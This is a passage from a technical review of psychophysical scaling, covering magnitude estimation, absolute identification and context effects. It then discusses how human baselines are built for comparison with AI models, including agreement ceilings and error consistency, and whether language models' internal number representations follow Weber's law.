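In one experiment, people judged the brightness of a grey disk on a larger grey square. The disk looks darker on a lighter square, so its apparent brightness depends on the luminance of both. The experiment used a factorial design, combining three levels of one luminance with four levels of the other. If the disk and the square make separate contributions that add up, changing the square should shift the brightness of every disk by the same amount. Plotting the answers for each square then gives parallel curves, provided that the answers are proportional to brightness. Suppose four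 disks have brightnesses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on one square and 3, 5, 7 and 9 on another, so the gap is always 1. If people reported each brightness multiplied by itself, the gaps would be 5, 9, 13 and 17, and the curves would spread apart.

One group rated brightness on a graphic scale, another estimated ratios directly, and a third used magnitude estimation. The first two groups produced roughly parallel curves, while the third group's curves spread apart. Estimating ratios did not by itself make the curves spread, so Masin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the multiplication and division that magnitude estimation requires.

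A defender of magnitude estimation can reply that parallel curves support only the combination of two assumptions, that the effects of the disk and the square add and that the method doesn't distort the answers. The effects might instead multiply, which should make the curves spread apart, and the other two methods might have made the curves parallel by compressing the answers. Masin and colleagues' interpretation is simpler, because it doesn't require two different methods to introduce the same distortion.

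The experiment by Garner that Stevens cited had already cast doubt on whether people can judge ratios and differences separately. Going from 1 to 2 is a larger ratio but a smaller difference than going from 7 to 9, so if people can judge the two separately, their ratio and difference judgements should put some pairs in opposite orders. For heaviness, Birnbaum and Veit found the same order for both kinds of judgement, while Rule, Curtis and Mullin reported two different orders. In *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984) investigated this conflict and concluded that people use one operation for both.

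### Judging each stimulus against the last

Some psychologists go further and argue that people don't compare a stimulus with any lasting memory of magnitudes. Much of their evidence comes from absolute identification, in which each stimulus in a set has its own label, usually its rank, and the person is given one stimulus at a time and has to name its label. In 1956 George Miller drew attention to how badly people do this. They can easily tell neighbouring tones apart when comparing them directly, but confuse them when they hear each one alone.

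Researchers measure performance in bits. Identifying one of N equally likely stimuli without error takes log₂ N bits, which is 2 bits for four stimuli and 3 bits for eight. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists limits of about 2 bits for the loudness of tones, 1.7 for saltiness and 2.4 to 3.0 for line length. A limit of 2 bits is equivalent to naming four tones perfectly, however many are in the set. Once people can tell neighbouring stimuli apart, wider spacing barely helps. In one experiment, spreading the tones over 363–652 hertz instead of 420–563 hertz had almost no effect.

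Stewart and colleagues propose that people judge the difference between the current stimulus and the previous one, then add it to the previous stimulus's correct label, which the experimenter has just told them. In a simplified version, with s for the rank of a stimulus,

answerₙ = sₙ₋₁ + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) + α(sₙ₋₁ − sₙ₋₂).

The last term is a trace of the previous difference, which the person confuses with the current one, and α is a small positive number. The equation simplifies to

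answerₙ = sₙ + α·sₙ₋₁ − α·sₙ₋₂.

The answer therefore shifts toward the previous stimulus and away from the one before it. If α is 0.1, a tone ranked 5 that follows tones ranked 3 and then 8 gets an average answer of 5.5. Experiments show both effects, though the shift away is weaker and extends over several earlier trials. Traces of older differences can explain this.

The limit on information comes from converting a difference between tones into a number of ranks. Suppose this conversion adds a random error with a standard deviation of one rank. Spacing the tones further apart doesn't raise the limit, because each rank then covers a larger difference and the error is still one rank. Adding more tones doesn't raise it either if the error grows with the number of labels.

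People name the end items correctly more often because there are fewer ways to get them wrong. If a person's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one rank, they name a tone in the middle of the set correctly about 38% of the time, when the error is less than half a rank in either direction. They name the highest tone correctly about 69% of the time, because an upward error still leads to the top label.

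Two earlier experiments support the account. Luce and colleagues found that people identified tones better when each was close in loudness to the one before, as expected if small differences are easier to judge than large ones. Ward and Lockhead had people guess the labels without any stimuli. The guesses still shifted toward the label the experimenter had just announced, so the shift cannot be a sensory effect.

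But people don't rely only on the current session. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the students who sorted tones into categories first heard the softest and loudest tones and were told to call them 1 and 10. They still used more extreme categories for the wide set of tones than for the narrow one, so they had some sense of loudness from outside the session. The account also relies on feedback after each trial, which magnitude estimation doesn't provide. Instructions also matter. *A dynamic theory of proportional judgment* reports that, for length, heaviness and roughness, successive answers were more closely related when people compared each stimulus with the previous one than when they used a long-term reference.

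### The averaging problem

Stevens usually averaged over people before fitting a curve, so a power law in his data may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose two people judge stimuli of 1, 10 and 100 units. One answers 1, 2 and 16, and the other answers 1, 8 and 16. Their geometric means are 1, 4 and 16, which fit a power law perfectly, with an exponent of 0.60. But the first person's curve bends upward on logarithmic axes and the second person's bends downward.

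Bernasconi and Seri give general mathematical reasons why averages would fit a power law better than individual data do. They also quote Green and Luce's warning against averaging over observers unless the form of the individual curves is known. Some researchers have found acceptable power laws for individuals, while others have rejected them.

In Fagot and Pokorny's experiment, most individuals' judgements fit a power law. Magnitude estimates departed from it significantly for only three of the 12 people in loudness and two in heaviness, although five estimates per stimulus is too few to detect small departures. The problem was mainly that the exponents differed between people. The average exponent for heaviness was 1.02, which suggests that people report weight almost in proportion, but individual exponents ranged from 0.55 to 1.75.

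### Absolute magnitude estimation

Defenders of direct scaling replied by changing the procedure. Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, argued that numbers have a fixed psychological size, which people acquire before age six. Absolute magnitude estimation uses no standard or modulus. People match how large a number feels to how strong a stimulus feels, and judge each stimulus independently. If the theory is right, a stimulus should get the same number whatever came before it.

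*Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects* (Foley, Cross and O'Reilly, 1990) tested this with triangles. Twenty students used the absolute procedure to judge areas from 1.5 to 12,288 square centimetres. Half saw the five smallest triangles and then the five largest, while the other half saw the two sets in the opposite order. The table gives the geometric mean of the answers.

| Order | Five smallest triangles | Five largest triangles |
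|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 1.2 | 54 |
| Largest first | 0.7 | 14 |

Students who had started with the smallest triangles gave the largest ones numbers almost four times as high as other students did. Foley and colleagues suggest that people begin near the middle of a comfortable range of numbers to leave room on both sides, then try to stay consistent.

The judgements were also partly absolute. Before seeing any other triangles, the students gave the large ones an average of 14 and the small ones 1.2. If they had judged triangles only against others in the session, both groups would have started with about the same number. The absolute theory is therefore partly right about the numbers people bring with them, but wrong that context makes no difference.

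Foley and colleagues also found context effects in Zwislocki and Goodman's own graphs. The average estimate for an 80-decibel sound ranged from about 17 to about 80, depending on the first sound in the session. The group in Ward and colleagues' study whose exponent fell from 0.48 to 0.32 was also using absolute magnitude estimation. Zwislocki argued that finding one set of conditions in which an absolute scale holds is enough to prove that it exists, and that failures under other conditions don't refute it. That is logically sound, but a scale that no longer holds when the experimenter starts with a different triangle isn't much use for comparing experiments.

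### What holds across procedures

Stevens's results are easy to repeat with his own procedure. Mertens and colleagues averaged their data as he had and, with the standard scale, got exponents of 0.38 for brightness and 1.72 for redness, close to the 0.33 and 1.70 his laboratory had found about half a century earlier. Changing the method affects the exponent more for some sensations than for others. In Fagot and Pokorny's experiment, the average exponent for loudness was 0.42 with magnitude estimation and 0.41 when people estimated ratios to a standard. For heaviness, it was 1.02 with the first method and 1.35 with the second.

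The finding that people compress brightness and loudness is therefore fairly safe. The exponent for brightness stayed below 1 in every version of Mertens and colleagues' experiment, with a highest value of 0.82. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, every student who judged loudness with numbers or categories also had an exponent below 1. The exact exponents are much less certain, since Mertens and colleagues cite values for loudness from 0.24 to 0.85. Whether people expand heaviness at all depends on the method and the person. The choice between a power law and a straight line can also depend on details of the fit, as it did for brightness.

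People's judgements are also consistently pulled toward the previous stimulus. Stewart and colleagues found strong sequential effects in every absolute identification experiment they knew of, and the same pull appears in magnitude estimation and matching. Its size varies with the instructions and how clearly people can see or hear the stimuli.

Forced choice avoids the problems with numbers, but context still affects its results. Dopkins and McIntire (2022), in *Greater sensitivity in separation discrimination with closer spacing of separation levels tested*, had people judge whether two dots were further apart than a standard pair. People were more sensitive to the difference when the test separations were closer together. Similarly, in one of the timing experiments that Wearden and Lejeune reviewed, smaller steps between durations produced steeper response curves.

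## How human results are turned into baselines for models

A human baseline is the human result that researchers compare with a model's result. People's judgements vary with the range of stimuli, the order of trials and the instructions, so no single figure describes how well they judge the length of a tone or the number of dots. To set a baseline, researchers can take a range of values from the literature, repeat a published experiment, collect new answers from people on the items given to the model, or calculate what the best possible observer would do.

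### Four kinds of baseline

A published range can serve as a baseline without a new experiment on people. Examples are the CV of 0.10 to 0.16 for timing without counting, and the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that researchers use for number. A model whose CV for durations is 0.60 clearly doesn't time as precisely as people. A model whose CV is 0.13 might, but the human figures came from other stimuli and instructions, and such details can matter a great deal. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people estimated proportions from arrays of icons, and most of the variation in their performance came from how the icons were arranged.

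A range also contains no information about individual items. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 vision models count the colours in a field of dots, a task in which people reach a limit at about 6 to 12 colours. The researchers could check whether the models' accuracy reflected the same limit, and it did not in any family of models. They could not check whether models and people failed on the same pictures, because no trial-by-trial human data existed.

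A replication runs a published experiment on a model to see whether the same effect appears, as Abbood and colleagues did with familiar tunes. The effect can be informative even if the model's absolute figures differ from people's. For example, a model's exponent might fall when the range of stimuli widens, as people's did in Ward and colleagues' experiment. But the original effect may not be repeatable, or the researchers may change the task when they turn it into a prompt.

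*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 published experiments, mostly on common-sense reasoning, into a format that works for both people and models, then reran 15 of them with 521 new participants. On average, the new participants' mean answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Even new people fell 16 points short of a perfect match, so most, but not all, of the model's 38-point shortfall reflects a real difference from the original participants. A model may also have been trained on the original paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the paper's exact title from the experimental materials in 29 of 175 cases, but models that recalled titles better on an experiment did not fit its human data significantly better.

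New human data on the same items given to models allow the most direct comparison, but they describe people only under the procedure used. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures and gave the same questions to 20 models. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they scored 67%, and 13 models did better. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they scored 81%, and only six models did better, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

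A normative standard uses a calculation as the baseline instead of human results. The ideal observer makes the best judgement that the available information allows, so comparing a model with it shows how much information the model wastes, but not whether the model resembles a person. The best answer also depends on the observer's noise. In the earlier example of intervals averaging 800 milliseconds, an ideal observer with 10% noise estimates a 950-millisecond interval at 879 on average, while one without noise answers 950. A person who answers 879 and a model that answers 950 may therefore both be making the best use of the information they have.

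### Converting one measure into another

Published figures for human precision use several definitions, which give different values for the same person. For example, if someone's repeated estimates of a 2.0-second tone average 2.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 10%.

This person now compares tones with a 2.0-second standard that they know perfectly, so that only the comparison tone adds noise. If that tone is longer by Δ, the probability that it seems longer is

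P = Φ(Δ / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ reaches 0.75 when Δ/σ is 0.674. The threshold is therefore 0.674 × 0.2 = 0.135 seconds, or 6.7% of the standard.

If the person has to hear both tones, both add noise. Independent variances add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283 seconds. The threshold rises to 0.674 × 0.283 = 0.191 seconds, or 9.5%. Some researchers use the 84% point instead of the 75% point because it lies one standard deviation from the middle.

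| Measure, for the same observer | Value |
|---|---|
| CV of repeated estimates | 10% |
| 75% threshold, noiseless standard | 6.7% |
| 75% threshold, both tones noisy | 9.5% |
| 84% threshold, both tones noisy | 14.1% |

Suppose a published human threshold is 6.7%. If it came from a task with a noiseless standard, the human CV is 10%, so a model whose estimates have a CV of 8% is more precise than people. Comparing the model's 8% directly with the 6.7% threshold would make the model appear noisier.

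The same mistake can occur within a single experiment. If a prompt gives the standard as text ("2.0 seconds") and the comparison as audio, the model has a nearly noiseless standard. A person who hears both tones should have a threshold about 1.4 times as high as the model's, even if hearing a tone adds the same noise for both.

The conversion also works in reverse. The invented listener from the first section had a Weber fraction of 10%. If both tones are equally noisy, this implies noise of about 10.5% per tone, close to the listener's CV of 11%. If the standard is noiseless, it implies about 15%.

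These calculations assume normal, independent noise of the same size for both tones. Under scalar variability the longer tone is slightly noisier, which raises the 9.5% to about 10%. Estimates in seconds also contain noise from choosing a number, and rounding can distort them further. Measuring people and models with the same task and definition is therefore safer than converting the results afterwards.

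### How well people predict one another

People disagree with one another, so researchers need to know how closely one group of people matches another before they can say that a model falls short. This is the human–human ceiling. To estimate it, they divide the participants at random into two halves, average each half's answers to every item, and correlate the two sets of averages. Each half contains only half the people and is noisier than the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

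r_full = 2r / (1 + r).

If the answers of any two individuals correlate at 0.30, the averages of two groups of ten will correlate at 0.81, because averaging cancels out much of the individual variation. The correction raises this to 0.90 for a group of twenty. The ceiling for the same people could therefore be 0.30, 0.81 or 0.90, depending on whether the comparison is between individuals, groups of ten or groups of twenty.

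Wu and colleagues repeated the random split 100 times for each of 179 experiments. They measured agreement as the share of variation in one set of answers that another set accounts for. The corrected ceiling was 0.93 for experiments using text and 0.92 for those using video. The best of their 50 models, which were released between April 2024 and April 2026, reached 0.59 for text and 0.43 for video.

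A model can sometimes exceed the ceiling. If two people's judgements correlate at 0.30, a model that predicted the true average perfectly would correlate with each person's judgements at √0.30, or about 0.55. It would agree with people better than they agree with one another because its predictions contain no noise. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes this point about essay marking, where agreement between two human markers understates what a scoring system could achieve, especially if the markers are inconsistent.

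In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge rated 168 images. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58 with each individual but 0.73 with the majority opinion. Comparing 0.73 with 0.53 would make the judge look much better than a person, but most of the difference comes from combining the people's ratings.

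### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose the invented listener and three models each judge 100 pairs of tones, and all of them are right 80 times. They could still be wrong about different pairs. Error consistency measures this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the proportion of trials on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and p_exp is the proportion expected if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are a and b, then p_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 in this example.

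| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | p_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 14 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Model C | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Model A mostly fails on the same pairs as the listener, Model B's errors are unrelated to the listener's, and Model C never fails on a pair that the listener also gets wrong. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that when accuracies are equal, κ can be read as the proportion of copied responses. On that reading, Model A behaves as if it copied 63% of its responses from the listener and produced the rest independently.

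However, two observers can have a positive κ without judging in the same way. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so close that everyone is right 60% of the time. Two observers whose errors are otherwise unrelated would both score 80% and have a κ of 0.25. Small differences are hard for almost any observer, so researchers who study duration or number should also calculate κ within groups of similarly difficult trials.

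Unequal accuracy creates the opposite problem by limiting how high κ can go. If the listener is right 80% of the time and a model 95%, κ can't exceed 0.35, even if the listener also misses every pair that the model misses. If the model is always right, κ is 0. Klein and colleagues recommend making the task hard enough that people are right half the time, which removes this effect of the model's accuracy. That works when there are many possible answers, but in a choice between two tones, people who are right half the time are guessing.

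Estimating κ precisely also takes many trials. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they reanalysed published comparisons, the general gap between people and vision models remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

Athreya and Malladi used published answers from ten people who had named objects from their silhouettes, and took the average κ between pairs of these people as the human ceiling. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached this ceiling, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The count of four is uncertain because there were only 80 test images, and the models' higher accuracy may itself have lowered some of the κ values. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, but each image had only one human answer,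 so nobody can calculate κ between two people.

Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, found a similar separation between accuracy and resemblance to human responses in visual memory tasks. They recruited 20 people per task and correlated the models' results with people's, trial by trial. Four pretrained vision-language models approached or exceeded human accuracy but matched the pattern of human responses less well than most of the smaller models the researchers had trained on the tasks using images.

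For numerical estimates, κ does not measure the direction of errors. If a display has 20 dots and a person answers 17 and a model answers 23, the trial counts as agreement because both are wrong. Correlating the signed errors would reveal the difference.

### Who the people are

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise words, animals and faces hidden in pictures. Seven people each answered one of two sets of 60 questions and averaged 66%. Three models answered one of the same sets, so that people and models could be compared on identical questions. Only two people had answered that set, and they averaged 67%. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%.

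If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% margin of error for an average of seven people is about 9 points, which is small compared with the gap in *GestaltBench*. For two people it is about 90 points, because two scores give a very poor estimate of how much people differ. Seven people are therefore enough to establish a large difference but not a small one, and *SonicBench* had only three listeners. Pu and colleagues had also removed pictures whose hidden content people could not recognise, which favours people.

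The average of a group's answers can be a misleading baseline for a model. If 100 people independently estimate a tone without bias, each with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.15, the average of their answers has a CV of only 0.015. A model with a CV of 0.05 would look noisy next to this average, although it is three times as precise as each person. Averaging also cancels opposite biases, so the average can be correct even if every person's answer is wrong.

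People may also have different profiles of abilities. *Distinct Rhythmic Competencies Identified via Internet‐Based Assessment* (Fiveash, 2026) found some people who produced rhythms well but perceived them poorly, and others who were good at perceiving a beat but weak at remembering rhythmic sequences. A researcher can avoid these problems by calculating bias and noise for each person and reporting where the model falls among those people. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per trial and found that its answers varied little, so ten runs are more like one consistent person answering ten times and cannot substitute for a group of people.

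Expertise and practice change the baseline too. Expert percussionists show less central tendency bias than other people, and Kristofferson's CV was about 0.05 early in his 260 sessions, well below the usual human range. A comparison with such people can show whether a model reaches expert level, but it is weak evidence of how typical listeners perform.

Online testing makes larger samples affordable, though researchers have less control over the equipment. In Kang and colleagues' study, however, image durations varied more in the laboratory than online. Images meant to last 80 milliseconds lasted a median of 83.9 milliseconds online, according to the software's logs, and 90% lasted between 80.3 and 85.1. In the laboratory, the median was 87.4 milliseconds, and 90% lasted between 69 and 121. An error of 4 milliseconds is 5% of an 80-millisecond stimulus but 0.2% of a 2-second one.

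Response devices add noise, which matters mainly for short intervals. If a keyboard adds random errors with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, a person whose true CV is 0.10 will appear to have a CV of 0.125 at 200 milliseconds, but the effect is negligible at 2 seconds.

Many reports leave out details that readers need to judge such problems. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of picture understanding and found that 52 gave no human result. Another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

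*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers describe how they recruited people and got them to perform, the results, and how the human test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. These recommendations concern tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but they apply equally well to tests of perception. Kang and colleagues add the viewing conditions, the number of people per item and how much those people agreed. For duration, a report should also define the threshold, give the range and order of the stimuli, and state whether people could count during the task.

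### Signatures that separate people from machines

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) instead used human data to tell whether a person or an AI agent had completed a task. They designed 30 short browser tasks and collected results from 97 people and from 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents received screenshots and sent back actions such as clicks.

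Besides an overall score, the researchers measured patterns in each respondent's performance. In the numerosity task, respondents chose which of two sets had more items. The researchers measured how much accuracy depended on difficulty, how steeply it rose with the numerical distance between the sets, and whether the respondent favoured one answer. A person who estimates should do worse when the numbers are close, but a model that counts exactly should not. In the rhythm task, respondents tapped in time with a beat, and the researchers measured the taps' average error, spread and drift, as well as the coefficient of variation of the intervals between them.

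For each of the 30 tasks, the researchers trained a classifier to tell people from agents. They measured its success as the probability that it would rank a random human run as more human than a random agent run, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the 13 tasks where agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's, classifiers that used only the scores averaged 0.55, while those that used the other features averaged 0.88. These averages cover tasks as different as gambling and visual search, so they don't show how distinctive people's number judgements or tapping are on their own.

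A successful classifier doesn't show that an agent perceives number or rhythm differently from people. An agent that works from screenshots needs time to receive an image, produce an answer and act, and these delays could affect its taps whatever its sense of rhythm. Each task had at most ten trials, and a standard deviation estimated from ten answers is typically off by about a quarter. Rmus and colleagues acknowledge that their human sample was fairly small and came from a single pool, so "human-like" here means similar to those 97 people.

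Models can also learn the signatures. In three decision tasks, the researchers trained a small Qwen2.5 model to match the human averages for particular features. Its average distance from people on those features fell from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.06. On untrained features of the same tasks, the distance was 0.32, and on other tasks it was 0.73, little better than before training.

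## Do models share human compression and human noise?

People's ability to tell numbers apart fits both a logarithmic mental scale with constant noise and an evenly spaced one with noise that grows with magnitude, and psychologists can't inspect the scale to see which is right. Researchers can read the internal values of an open-weight AI model, so they can test separately whether its distances between numbers are compressed, whether its choices depend on the ratio of two numbers, and whether its noise grows with magnitude.

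A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a program that stores the logarithm of every number to 15 decimal places has fully compressed distances but no noise, so it never confuses 100 with 101.

### Distances inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of values called a hidden state. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, published in March 2026 by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, uses hidden states to measure how far apart a model places different quantities. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the number's hidden states over the sentences. Cacioli then measured the distance between these averages for all 325 pairs of numbers at each layer.

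If a model spaces numbers evenly, 100 and 200 should be ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, whereas logarithmic spacing would make the two distances equal. Cacioli's main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, small open models from 2024, and covered the upper half of each model's layers. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing at all 16 of these layers in each model. At the layers where Llama's pattern was clearest, logarithmic spacing accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for even spacing. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, where logarithmic spacing also fitted better at every layer tested, though the fit was looser.

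Cacioli also fitted a power law and got an exponent of about 0.01. When an exponent a is that small, nᵃ is almost exactly 1 + a ln n, so the fitted curve is effectively logarithmic. Cacioli compares this exponent with Stevens's 0.33 for brightness and concludes that the models compress more than any human sense. That comparison is doubtful because Stevens's exponents describe the numbers people report, and Cacioli didn't ask the models to report anything.

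The number of digits explains only a small part of the logarithmic pattern. It rises by one with each tenfold increase, so a model that registered only the length of a numeral would also appear logarithmic. But in Cacioli's analysis, digit count accounted for 8–15% of the variation in distances, while log magnitude accounted for 55–63%.

### Logarithms, straight lines and digits

Other researchers have described the same kind of hidden states as logarithmic, linear or built from separate digits. Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took numbers near successive powers of ten and found the single direction along which their hidden states varied most. They then measured how much each step between powers of ten grew relative to the last, which would be a factor of 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on an evenly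 spaced one. In six models, the fitted factor ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, close to logarithmic or even more compressed. But in Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were hardly in order along this direction, so their spacing means little. Along the direction that best predicted the numbers, the factor ranged from 1.15 to almost 15.

They also tested random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the letter strings showed growth of 0.53 and 0.60 per step and lined up by assigned value nearly as well as the numbers did. Letter strings have no magnitude, so some of the apparent compression in this experiment probably comes from string length.

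The "linear" side of the dispute rests partly on a misunderstanding of the word. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes, which try to recover a quantity as a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state. The probes did well on Llama 2 and Mistral models, but they predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number. "Linearly" here means that a weighted sum can recover the quantity, not that the model spaces numbers evenly, so the result is compatible with Cacioli's. The probes were also imprecise. At every layer, they came within 1% of the true value for fewer than half of the numbers.

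Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that such imprecision is a sign that models encode numbers digit by digit. Their probes decoded each digit separately as one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle, with 9 next to 0. For numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that treated the whole number as one position on a larger circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

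Llama's mistakes also reflected how numbers are written in digits. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in only one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. A system that relied on an approximate sense of magnitude should make far fewer errors comparing 121 with 821 than comparing 121 with 128.

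To test whether the model uses this code, Levy and Geva altered the hidden state to add 5 to one digit, wrapping around after 9. Changing the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. These results are much better than chance, but the model may also use other codes alongside the digits. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that different families of models develop nearly interchangeable codes made of repeating waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers also marks the last digit.

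A hidden state has thousands of values, so it can contain both an approximate magnitude and the digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found signs of both in models' answers. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from logarithmic distance and from edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one numeral into the other. For example, 199 is closer to 200 in logarithmic distance but closer to 299 in edit distance. On average, logarithmic distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings, edit distance alone for 21%, and the two together for 73%.

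The mixture depended on the prompt. When the researchers labelled the numerals as text strings, logarithmic distance fell to 41% and edit distance rose to 31%. Labelling them as integers raised logarithmic distance to 65% and lowered edit distance to 16%, so edit distance still mattered. Edit distance could also lead models to choose wrongly. In one task, a model needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and had to choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such problems, Llama-3.1-70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. Anyone using written numbers to test a model for Weber's law therefore needs pairs in which shared digits don't correlate with similar magnitudes.

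### Do number frequencies explain the compression?

Efficient coding could explain the logarithmic compression. A system that represents common values more finely will compress large numbers if they are rare. Cacioli counted six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as 1/n⁰·⁷⁷, whereas exactly logarithmic compression would require 1/n.

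The paper treats 0.77 as close enough, but the difference matters. If the internal scale's slope is proportional to frequency, then

F′(n) ∝ n⁻⁰·⁷⁷, so F(n) ∝ n⁰·²³ plus a constant.

On this scale, the stretch from 100 to 1,000 would be almost three times as long as the stretch from 1 to 10. The models' exponent of about 0.01 is closer to a logarithmic scale, on which the two stretches are equal. The simplest version of efficient coding therefore correctly predicts compression, but less of it than Cacioli found. The count is also only a stand-in for the text these models learned from.

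A stronger test would change the frequencies and train a new model. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, came close by training small models on altered web text. In one version, they replaced every number with another drawn at random, which kept the overall frequencies but removed any connection between a number and its surroundings. This model still had repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so frequencies alone were enough to produce them, but a linear classifier could not tell odd numbers from even ones using the model's number codes. Fu and colleagues did not measure compression, so their results don't show whether a model would still space numbers logarithmically if its training text contained large numbers as often as small ones.

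### From distances to choices

Cacioli presented pairs of expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" and asked which represented the larger quantity. The larger number was 1.05 to 3 times the smaller.

| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04–0.36 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 74.8% | 0.53 | not reported |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04–1.53 |

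The ratio of the numbers predicted accuracy better than their difference did in Llama and Qwen, but the difference predicted it better in Mistral. The internal distances between numbers were logarithmic in all three models, so this compression doesn't guarantee that a model's choices depend on ratios.

The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen lie inside the human range of 0.10 to 0.25 that the paper uses, but this is weak evidence that the models are as precise as people, because the intervals also include much better and much worse precision. The smallest number above 100 that Llama can tell from 100 could be anywhere from 104 to 136. For Qwen, it could be anywhere from 104 to 253.

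Llama's accuracy also depended less on the ratio between the numbers than a person's would. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57% of the time when two numbers differed by 5%, and practically always when one was three times the other. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75% to 89% over the same range. Noise in a sense of magnitude can't easily explain mistakes about numbers that differ by a factor of three. Llama may instead have identified the exact value of most expressions and got some of the others wrong, which would make errors fairly common at every ratio. On pairs of plain numerals, both Llama and Qwen were right 99.9% of the time. People rarely make mistakes with numerals either, but they take longer when the numbers are close, which accuracy scores can't show.

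*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found a larger gap between hidden states and answers. Models were asked to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, although a linear classifier could read the right answer from their hidden states in 94–99% of cases. Two of the models almost always picked the second number, whatever the values. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time. Its errors were most common when the numbers were close, but some occurred at every ratio.

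When the researchers used the models' hidden states to estimate each number's magnitude separately and then compared the estimates, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. A classifier trained on the comparison itself, using the same hidden states, stayed much more accurate in four of the seven models. Those four models therefore seem to use a more exact method than comparing two rough magnitudes.

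To test which layers influence the model's choices, Cacioli shifted hidden states along the direction that best tracked magnitude and compared the effect with that of a shift in a random direction. In Llama, the magnitude shift had 4.1 times the effect of the random one at layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23, where the distances were most clearly logarithmic. In Mistral, the ratios were 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. The mismatch between how clearly logarithmic a layer's distances are and how much the layer influences choices is therefore large in Llama and slight in Mistral.

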